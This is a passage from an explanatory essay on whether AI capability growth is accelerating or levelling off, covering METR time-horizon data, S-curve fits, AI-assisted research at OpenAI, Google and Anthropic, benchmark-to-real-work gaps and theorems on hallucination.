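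METR's figures imply a stronger loop than Naam's estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the doubled pace with the 80% share and concludes that AI's help alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In the simple model, that corresponds to an r of about 0.4, which is two to four times Naam's value but less than half of what a runaway would need. METR's findings therefore count against Naam's view that there was no sign of acceleration, but they are consistent with the view that an explosion is not close.

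What happens next depends on whether r rises. Lifland and colleagues expect it to rise as AI takes over more of the research. They now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their minds, so their forecast shares its weaknesses. The report relies on evidence from one company, most of it hidden, and on a guess at AI's share.

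Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, takes neither side. Smith thinks Naam's case rests on many assumptions, and doubts that the answer matters much in practice because AI is improving so fast either way. With a weak feedback loop, progress would depend on growing budgets and staff and would slow if they stopped growing, but that doesn't imply it is slowing now.

### Where the measures could mislead together

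Several of these findings overlap. Anthropic's internal index and the time horizon both closely follow Epoch AI's index, so faster progress on all three does not amount to three fully independent findings.

They also share a bias towards tasks with clear answers. Models did much worse on the judgement tasks in METR's update, and Hong reports that neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's index met its standard for an employee on real work.

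dprkay suggests that the way researchers build benchmarks may also push index scores towards a straight line. Researchers tend to write tests that current models fail but the next few generations might pass, and developers then train for those tests. This could make a real slowdown or speed-up look milder than it was.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that words such as "accelerating" and "hitting the wall" require a scale with equal steps, which no measure of AI capability has. The capability index, for example, has an arbitrary scale, which does undermine claims about gradual curves. Claims about a sudden change of slope are less affected, because any smooth change of scale stretches the scores just before and just after the break by nearly the same factor. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than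 any claim that progress has been curving upwards since.

Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 to date. This growth is hard to reconcile with stalled progress because customers pay for useful work, although revenue also rises when businesses adopt AI that already exists. The acceleration is also partly an effect of adding companies together. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up. Similarly, the record score on the capability index can start rising faster when a company that was behind but improving faster takes the lead.

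## What would count as evidence of a plateau?

AI progress has not slowed for long so far, but a plateau could still be near. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a chart can keep rising steeply until shortly before it flattens. This resemblance also makes it hard to tell whether the curve has already started to bend, as some people think it has.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

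The simplest S-curve with a ceiling K is

S = K · x / (K + x)

where x is the exponential that progress would have followed without the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, S is almost equal to x. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. When x reaches the ceiling itself, the S-curve is halfway up and 50% below.

Suppose time horizons double every four months but will level off at 50 hours. When an exponential with no ceiling reaches 5 hours, the S-curve is at about 4 hours 33 minutes. Nobody could detect that 27-minute gap, because METR's first confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. Kwa admitted in the January 2026 note for METR to not knowing whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

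The top of that interval is 4.2 times METR's central estimate. At that precision, one model's result would not be enough to rule out the exponential until the exponential was 4.2 times as high as the S-curve. That would happen 20 months after the exponential passed 5 hours, when the S-curve had reached 76% of its ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate. That would shorten the wait to about 15 months.

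Results from several models give a clearer picture than results from one. All the models attempt the same tasks, so they share part of the error, and this shared part barely affects the trend. But errors in the longest tasks mainly affect the results of the strongest models, where a bend in the trend would appear. People have completed only 5 of those 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR relies on estimates for the rest.

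METR does not fit S-curves to its chart, partly because small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The formula above shows why. If the exponential predicts 300 minutes, a score of 290 implies a ceiling of 145 hours, a score of 270 implies 45 hours, and a score of 240 implies 20. This sensitivity is an equally good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling whether it is close to current scores or far above them. METR's exponential explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and an S-curve far below its ceiling would fit about as well.

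### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

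They accepted that continued exponential improvement was also plausible. The version they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a blunter title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

The error figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Ge and colleagues fitted and judged the curves on the same 15 models, so the comparison doesn't show which curve predicts better. They also measured the errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. A 10% miss on GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes gives a squared error of 0.3, while a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives 300, a thousand times as much. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where those two misses count equally, so it was bound to do worse on squared error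 in minutes, which the fit didn't minimise.

Recent models arguably deserve more weight because a plateau would show up in them first, but their horizons are also the least certain. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes are both well within that uncertainty.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a mechanism in which a model's base ability is multiplied by a factor for its reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability flattened first, and reasoning kept the total rising for a while.

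This two-part model had a mean squared error of 204 when both parts were S-curves and 2,875 when both were exponentials. The gap is not decisive evidence for the S-curves. METR's single exponential is a special case of the two-exponential version, with almost no contribution from reasoning, so the two-exponential version should be able to match its error of 340. The error was eight times that because Ge and colleagues fitted the model to successes on individual tasks but measured its error on horizons in minutes. They acknowledge that differences in fitting make such comparisons unfair.

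They also proved a theorem about several technologies whose contributions are multiplied together, each following an S-curve, with inflection points spread evenly over time. Before any technology reaches its inflection point, they all grow exponentially, and so does their product. Each time one flattens, the product's growth rate falls. After the last inflection point, nothing is left to drive growth, and the product levels off.

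The proof is sound, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. If a fixed number of technologies each have a ceiling, their product must have one too. But the theorem doesn't limit how many technologies there will be, and a new one every few years could postpone the plateau indefinitely. In the theorem's simplified model, the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. In the version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, growth can speed up because reasoning contributes only from late 2024. They conclude that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which curve-fitting can't determine. Base models have also improved faster in 2026, at least in OpenAI's figures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had already levelled off.

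### How that forecast turned out

The paper does not state the S-curve's ceiling, but a curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, here 6 June 2025. The leading models on either side of that date were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks was 289 minutes, already above that, although its interval began at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, with an interval beginning at 5.3 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

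METR measured Opus 4.6 and Mythos on its newer tasks, which also raised the estimated horizons of older models, by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. Raising the fitted ceiling by the full 55% would put it at five to six hours. Mythos would still exceed that, but Opus 4.6 might not, since Barry's March note for METR (2026) reduced its estimated horizon to 5 hours 9 minutes by leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise in the human times.

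The two-part model's forecast flattens later, staying close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when a doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to roughly six hours. By November, leading models were finishing tasks that take a person a working week. The forecast of an early plateau was therefore wrong, and the seven-month exponential was much too slow.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten, ahead of solar power and falling birth rates. The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually. It gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose with successive generations of engines until it stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

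The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI would keep improving for about another seven years, with only a 22% chance of the trend ending within two. The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from September 2024, when reasoning models changed the trend's slope, the chance of another change within two years is nearly half. The rule is a useful response to people who assume that a plateau must be imminent, but it adds no evidence about AI itself.

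### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, takes a more careful approach, applying Bayesian statistics to the individual task results instead of fitting a curve to horizons that have already been estimated. Like the capability index, it estimates model abilities and task difficulties together, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It models ability over time with four alternative curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic to faster than exponential growth, a power law to growth either faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve to a plateau.

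All four fit METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts are very different:

| Shape of the ability curve | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The power law is informative because it can describe growth either slower or faster than exponential. The data favoured faster growth, which is evidence against a gradual slowdown in which each doubling takes longer than the last, but not against a ceiling further up. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and the data hardly moved that date from the one assumed at the start. METR's chart therefore gives little support to a forecast of either explosive growth or a plateau.

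A METR researcher replied that the chart goes back to 2019 and that the straight line or a power law slightly steeper than exponential would probably fit the full record best. A second analysis that included the older models didn't distinguish between the four shapes any better, but it showed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, that no single smooth curve fits well.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

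The LessWrong reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For example, if one-hour tasks are split equally into easy, typical and hard ones, and a model solves 99%, 80% and 20% of them respectively, it solves only 66% of one-hour tasks overall. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. The 50% horizons don't have this problem, because the hard and easy tasks balance out.

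METR had estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random. The figure for random tasks is closer to what users need to know, since they can rarely tell in advance whether a task is unusually hard for an AI.

METR researchers agreed with this definition but replied that their method already came close to it. They fit each model's curve to all the tasks, and the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. For the latest model in the reanalysis, METR's figure was 42 minutes, compared with 110 for typical tasks and 5 for random ones. The reanalysis's author conceded having been wrong to call METR's figure the typical horizon, but still doubted that it was the random-task horizon.

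A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the differences in difficulty found in the LessWrong analysis were really errors in METR's time estimates. If METR guesses that a task takes four hours when it takes one, the task will look unusually easy for its length. METR has only guessed how long many of its longest tasks take, so this explanation is plausible, but nobody has settled the question.

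The dispute matters more for reliability than for a plateau, because an error that divides every horizon by ten lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. In the reanalysis, switching from typical to random tasks delayed a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

### What a real plateau would look like

Nobody can identify a plateau early by fitting curves, so showing that one has occurred requires a prediction that came true and evidence that rules out other reasons for a flat chart.

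A test can provide evidence of a plateau only if it includes plenty of tasks that the best models still fail. METR's chart had too few of these for part of 2026, so it could not have measured how much better a model was if that model solved every task. The resulting noise also weakens claims of acceleration, as Understanding AI points out. METR's David Rein wrote of the Opus 4.6 figure, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

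Even with enough hard tasks, a benchmark can show a false slowdown if difficulty rises unevenly along its time scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, difficulty is nearly flat for tasks from 2 to 30 minutes, so models that kept improving steadily would move through that range quickly and then seem to slow down.

Several measures that don't all depend on the same skills should flatten together. A stall in both the capability index and the time horizon would amount to little more than one finding. It would be much stronger evidence if log-perplexity, judgement tasks and what customers will pay for also stalled. Epoch AI's test for acceleration, with a levelling curve added, is a good template, partly because it checks whether removing any single model would change which curve fits best. An apparent plateau shouldn't count if it depends on one disappointing release.

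Forecasters should also commit to predictions beforehand. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early 2026 post, predicted that growth in the time horizon would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. The prediction gives a date and a mechanism, so it can be proved wrong. METR's figures for November 2026 still imply roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown would now have to come in 2027. A return to the earlier pace of about threefold a year would be evidence of a slowdown rather than a plateau. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was also useful because it gave a range as well as a central guess, so readers could tell how surprising the result was.

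To count as evidence of a plateau, a flat stretch also has to last much longer than the usual gap between releases. Among the 15 leading models that Ge and colleagues used, no gap after May 2024 was longer than 104 days, so three months without a new leading model is almost no evidence. The same data shows no new leading model for nearly 22 months between May 2020 and March 2022, yet rapid progress followed. A year without improvement would have been weak evidence in 2021, but it would be strong evidence now, when several companies release models every few months. At the recent pace, the horizon should grow tenfold in a year, and an error of a factor of two or even four couldn't hide that much growth.

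Public releases can also stall while research continues. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and it had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated the page. Some of the strongest models are not public at all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and had resolved more than 100 further open problems that were still unpublished. When METR got access to unreleased models at Anthropic, it found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

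A deliberate pause in training can stop progress, whereas a delayed release only hides it. If every leading company agreed to stop training larger models for a year, capability might level off, but this would not be evidence about the technology's limits. Dating models by when their training finished, rather than when they were released, would correct for delayed releases. For a pause in training, the better check is whether companies that didn't pause, or smaller experiments that continued, still produced improvements.

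### Why one model's failure says little about the next

People often support a claim of a plateau by listing what the latest model gets wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, whereas a measured capability lasts, because later models add to it.

METR's formula shows how quickly later models can come to succeed at tasks that earlier ones usually failed. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1 completes an eight-hour task about 11% of the time, which most users would call failure. After three doublings of the horizon, its successor succeeds half the time, and after five, 80% of the time. At one doubling every 3.6 months, five doublings take 18 months.

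Opus 4.5 scored zero on three of METR's public tasks. Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, solved one of them on every attempt and another on 83% of attempts, but still scored zero on the third. Failures can disappear within a single generation, and the ones that persist are far more informative. If five successive models fail a task while improving on others of the same length, that is good evidence of a specific weakness. It would be evidence of a general plateau only if many such tasks turned up across different kinds of work.

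Gusev and Bernal Neira ask researchers who report a failure to name the model and the date, and to repeat the test on later models. The same applies to successes, since a record score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that the next model will improve as much.

### What would count against continued growth

Someone who expects growth could use these conditions to dismiss every flat chart, blaming a saturated test, a hidden model or an unlucky release. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which results would change their mind.

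Suppose leading models have a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 400 hours a year later. At METR's older rate of one doubling every 196 days, it will reach about 145. A result near 145 on suitable tasks would show that the recent pace had not continued, though growth would still be exponential. Growth to only about 80 hours would be slower than anything in METR's long-run trend. If new models from several companies were still close to 40, and none of those companies had paused, a plateau would be the best explanation.

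The case for a plateau would be stronger if more computing and better recipes no longer reduced log-perplexity, and stronger base models no longer raised the ceiling on reinforcement learning, because both main sources of improvement would then be failing at once. If the horizon stayed flat while log-perplexity kept falling, that would suggest a problem with the test or with turning better prediction into useful work.

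Distinguishing 400 hours from 145 requires measurements accurate to within a factor of about 1.7. METR's intervals for its strongest models have been wider than that, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Tasks that take several hundred hours would help, but METR would have to pay a skilled person for months to time even one.

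## Do gains on benchmarks carry over to real work?

The capability index and METR's time horizons both come from tests, which can only include tasks that someone can write down, hand over and mark. Much paid work doesn't meet those conditions, so a person can accept that AI is improving quickly on these measures and still doubt that it is improving nearly as much at people's jobs.

A benchmark task might be to change a program until a failing check passes. An engineer is more likely to hear that customers find the monthly reports slow, and then has to work out which reports they mean, whether anyone still needs them and which colleagues would object to a change. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, begins by acknowledging that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". METR later noted that its tasks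 are all self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months require collaboration.

Naam calls the result a selection bias, which keeps messy work out of benchmarks even within computer science. Training may add to the bias. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly hacking puzzles and machine-learning jobs with public descriptions, and OpenAI has openly aimed its training at those skills. A company could lengthen its models' horizon this way without cheating, and the models might be no better at handling the monthly reports.

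### What OpenAI and Google found in their own offices

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives figures for ordinary work inside the company. A task here is a piece of work that one of OpenAI's researchers gave to a coding agent. OpenAI estimated how long each task would have taken a person and how often the agent finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

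| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones, but it varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but only 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier".

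It also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. If a team split its assignments evenly between monitoring and coding, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. With three monitoring jobs for every coding job, the success rate would rise to about 66% with the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

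The success rates could also be biased the other way, understating how much the agents improved, if researchers chose harder work over time even within each time band. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly tenfold rise since January in the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours.

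METR's formula can convert these rates into horizons. With each band set to its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the October figures give a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Faisal also reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about nine minutes for Google. The central estimate for OpenAI in Naam's essay works out to 12 minutes.

The Google figure is based on data the company released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some components of the work are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved.

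Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent can lead a task and still need help, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

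### How large is the gap?

Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the difference means. On 21 November, Naam tried to measure the difference using an 80% success rate, which is closer than 50% to what most employers would accept. *Where's my ten minute AGI* had argued, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour, that jobs much shorter than that could remain unautomated, partly because an agent that fails half the time is not reliable enough.

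Naam converted each model's benchmark score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an equivalent METR horizon. The resulting horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's internal horizon was 12 minutes, the one based on benchmarks was about six and a half hours. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overshot both companies' figures by a factor of more than 110.

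The essay also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those models may not be the ones that did the work inside the two companies, so 33 and 41 are the fairer ratios.

Naam addresses three objections in an addendum, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. The horizon doubles with about every five index points, so a five-point error in the conversion would roughly double or halve the ratio. To explain the whole 33-fold gap, the error would have to be about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. The choice of index might explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

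Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That would matter for a forecast about the whole industry, but it does little to explain the gap, because the comparison matches real work and benchmark scores for the same model. To explain the gap, Anthropic's models would have to be unusually good at turning test ability into useful work, and Anthropic has released too little data for outsiders to check whether they are.

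The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may easily ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to make a hopeless method work. Suppose 15% of the assignments at OpenAI were impossible. Without them, the October success rates would be 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 33. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability.

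The estimates also differ in whose working time they count, because METR's human times are for people new to the project. In 2025, on a handful of real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a job that OpenAI puts at 12 minutes might take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

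Measuring tasks in minutes may also exaggerate differences in their difficulty. Both companies' 80% horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that METR's longer tasks were barely harder than its shorter ones. If the same is true of real assignments, a slightly better agent could have a much longer horizon.

Together, these corrections could account for most of the gap, although nobody has published measurements of them on OpenAI's tasks. They would make METR's chart less misleading without making the agents more useful. When a researcher at OpenAI delegates a four-to-eight-hour job, the agent still finishes it without further help only about a third of the time.

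### Work that needs judgement

OpenAI's figures cover real work, but only work that somebody could define well enough to delegate. Agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security. For its November update, METR added tasks that no program can grade, including some that matter for automating AI research.

In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A research manager choosing between proposals has a similar problem, because there is no answer key but some proposals are still clearly better than others.

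METR did see improvement on the design task, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But clearing the bar evidently doesn't mean that METR would use the design, and a count of usable designs would have shown no progress.

These results are weak evidence about the pace of progress. The new suite has few judgement tasks, as Faisal notes, and most of its human completion times are estimates. The scores for evaluation design also depend on what METR finds useful, and another laboratory might have accepted a design it turned down. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them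 and said much more work is needed.

### Does finished work save time?

An agent can finish a task without saving anybody time, because a person has to explain the task and check the result. METR measured the overall effect on time in a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

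The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

People who thought that AI's benefits were imaginary often cited the trial. It was good evidence about how those tools affected programmers who knew their projects extremely well, but it is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

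Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thought the true gains were probably larger than it had measured. Between 30 and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so leaving them out would make AI look less useful than it was. METR decided that this reluctance to work without AI meant the design no longer worked, and began changing it. The reluctance is also some evidence that programmers found the tools useful.

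METR also looked at why models that did well on benchmarks had not saved programmers time in the first trial. It gave 18 tasks from the same kinds of projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common faults included missing documentation, inadequate tests and poor code quality. Passing the tests is enough on a benchmark, but a programmer may then need another half-hour to make the code usable.

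Checking AI's work can be a burden even when few people could do that work themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The programmers' mistaken impressions are also a reason to be careful with newer surveys. The median respondent among 101 people at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, but the question was hypothetical. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". On average, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, eleven times as much as before. That figure measures activity, so it would include any time agents spent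 on the wrong problem.

### Lower level or slower growth?

If real-work horizons are much shorter than benchmark horizons but grow equally fast, real work lags benchmarks by a fixed time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. METR found something like this in other domains, where the trends were similarly exponential but the levels differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

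Naam argues that growth is also slower, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep lengthening, and forecasts based on benchmarks would be further off each year.

The evidence from the two time bands in OpenAI's data is mixed. By METR's formula, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the seven-month doubling METR reported in 2025. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, which seems to support Naam.

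But an 80% horizon calculated this way is very sensitive to small changes in the results, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if they had completed 37%, it would be less than 10 minutes. A better result on long tasks shortens the horizon because it makes the fitted curve shallower, as Barry found with METR's own data. Direct results on short assignments would be a much better basis for judging whether the gap is widening.

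Agents' success on real assignments at OpenAI doubled in seven months. Even allowing for changes in what researchers delegated, that makes it hard to defend the claim that benchmark gains don't carry over at all. For work that people can define and check, the evidence better fits a delay between benchmark gains and gains in real work, probably of months to a couple of years. It is unclear whether the delay is growing. For work that depends on judgement, how far gains carry over is still mostly unmeasured. METR's few tasks show that models are behind people, but not how fast they are catching up.

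OpenAI could answer part of the question by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' past assignments, removing the impossible ones, and giving the rest to each new model. Changes in what researchers choose to delegate would then no longer affect the trend.

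## Is it proved that language models must state falsehoods?

People who say that AI errors cannot be engineered away can cite mathematical proofs, which the levelling-off claim lacks. Since 2023, researchers have published several theorems about hallucination, using different definitions of the term and different assumptions about the model. Their results therefore range from a fact about all computer programs to an error rate for one stage of training.

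### A truth constructed to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as any computer program that takes a piece of text and always returns another. They treat the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every possible text. By their definition, a model hallucinates if no amount of training makes it match the truth on every text.

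Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and list all the possible questions. Then record every model's answer to every question:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
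| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row changes each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2 and model 3 on question 3. Even if the lists of models and questions go on forever, every model is wrong on at least one question. If a program can list the models, a program can also compute the truth in the last row.

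A small change to the argument makes every model err infinitely often. The correct answer to question 100 is now one that none of the first 100 models gives, and every other question follows the same rule. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and every later one.

The proof implies that no model can learn every possible truth, however large it is and however much data it trains on. But it doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the actual world, because the proof defines the truth after the models are fixed, specifically to contradict them. Actual facts, such as gold's chemical symbol being Au, don't depend on what a model answers. The argument also doesn't rely on any property specific to language models, so it applies equally to a library catalogue. The theorem is consistent with a model that errs on half of all questions and with one that errs on one in a trillion, so it can't be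 used to estimate how often models err. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little insight into probabilities.

They also name tasks that real models cannot do. One is to list every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10^15 such strings, far more than any model could write out. Other tasks, such as finding numbers in a set that add up to a given total, are impossible for fast programs only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. A model asked for the list of strings could truthfully reply that it is too long, but the formal definition counts that reply as a hallucination because it is not the list.

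The theorem covers only models that learn the truth from examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues say it does not apply to a model that can consult a database or use a calculator, and conclude that models without such aids should not make safety-critical decisions automatically. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds "profound practical implications" in the theorem and recommends external aids and human intervention. The advice may well be good, but the diagonal argument is a poor reason for it, because the argument would apply equally to a model that almost never erred.

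### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

An infinite set of questions can make up a tiny share of what people ask. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user would see an error only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, partly in reply to popular accounts, on Wikipedia and elsewhere, that cite the diagonal argument as a fundamental limit on language models. They proved that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data. They also strengthened the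 diagonal argument by proving that there is a single truth on which every possible program fails, and showed that the two results are compatible.

The proof relies on a deliberately simple program, the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in its training data along with the answer. When given a question it has stored, it returns the answer. Otherwise it returns a blank. There are only finitely many short questions, and beyond some length questions become very rare, so with enough training data the program will have stored nearly every question that anyone will ask.

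This requires the most common training answer to each question to be correct, and the training questions to come from the same distribution as users' questions. The amount of data must also grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings as long as "who discovered radon". The world's stock of public human text, about 3 × 10^14 fragments, is smaller by a factor of more than 10^14.

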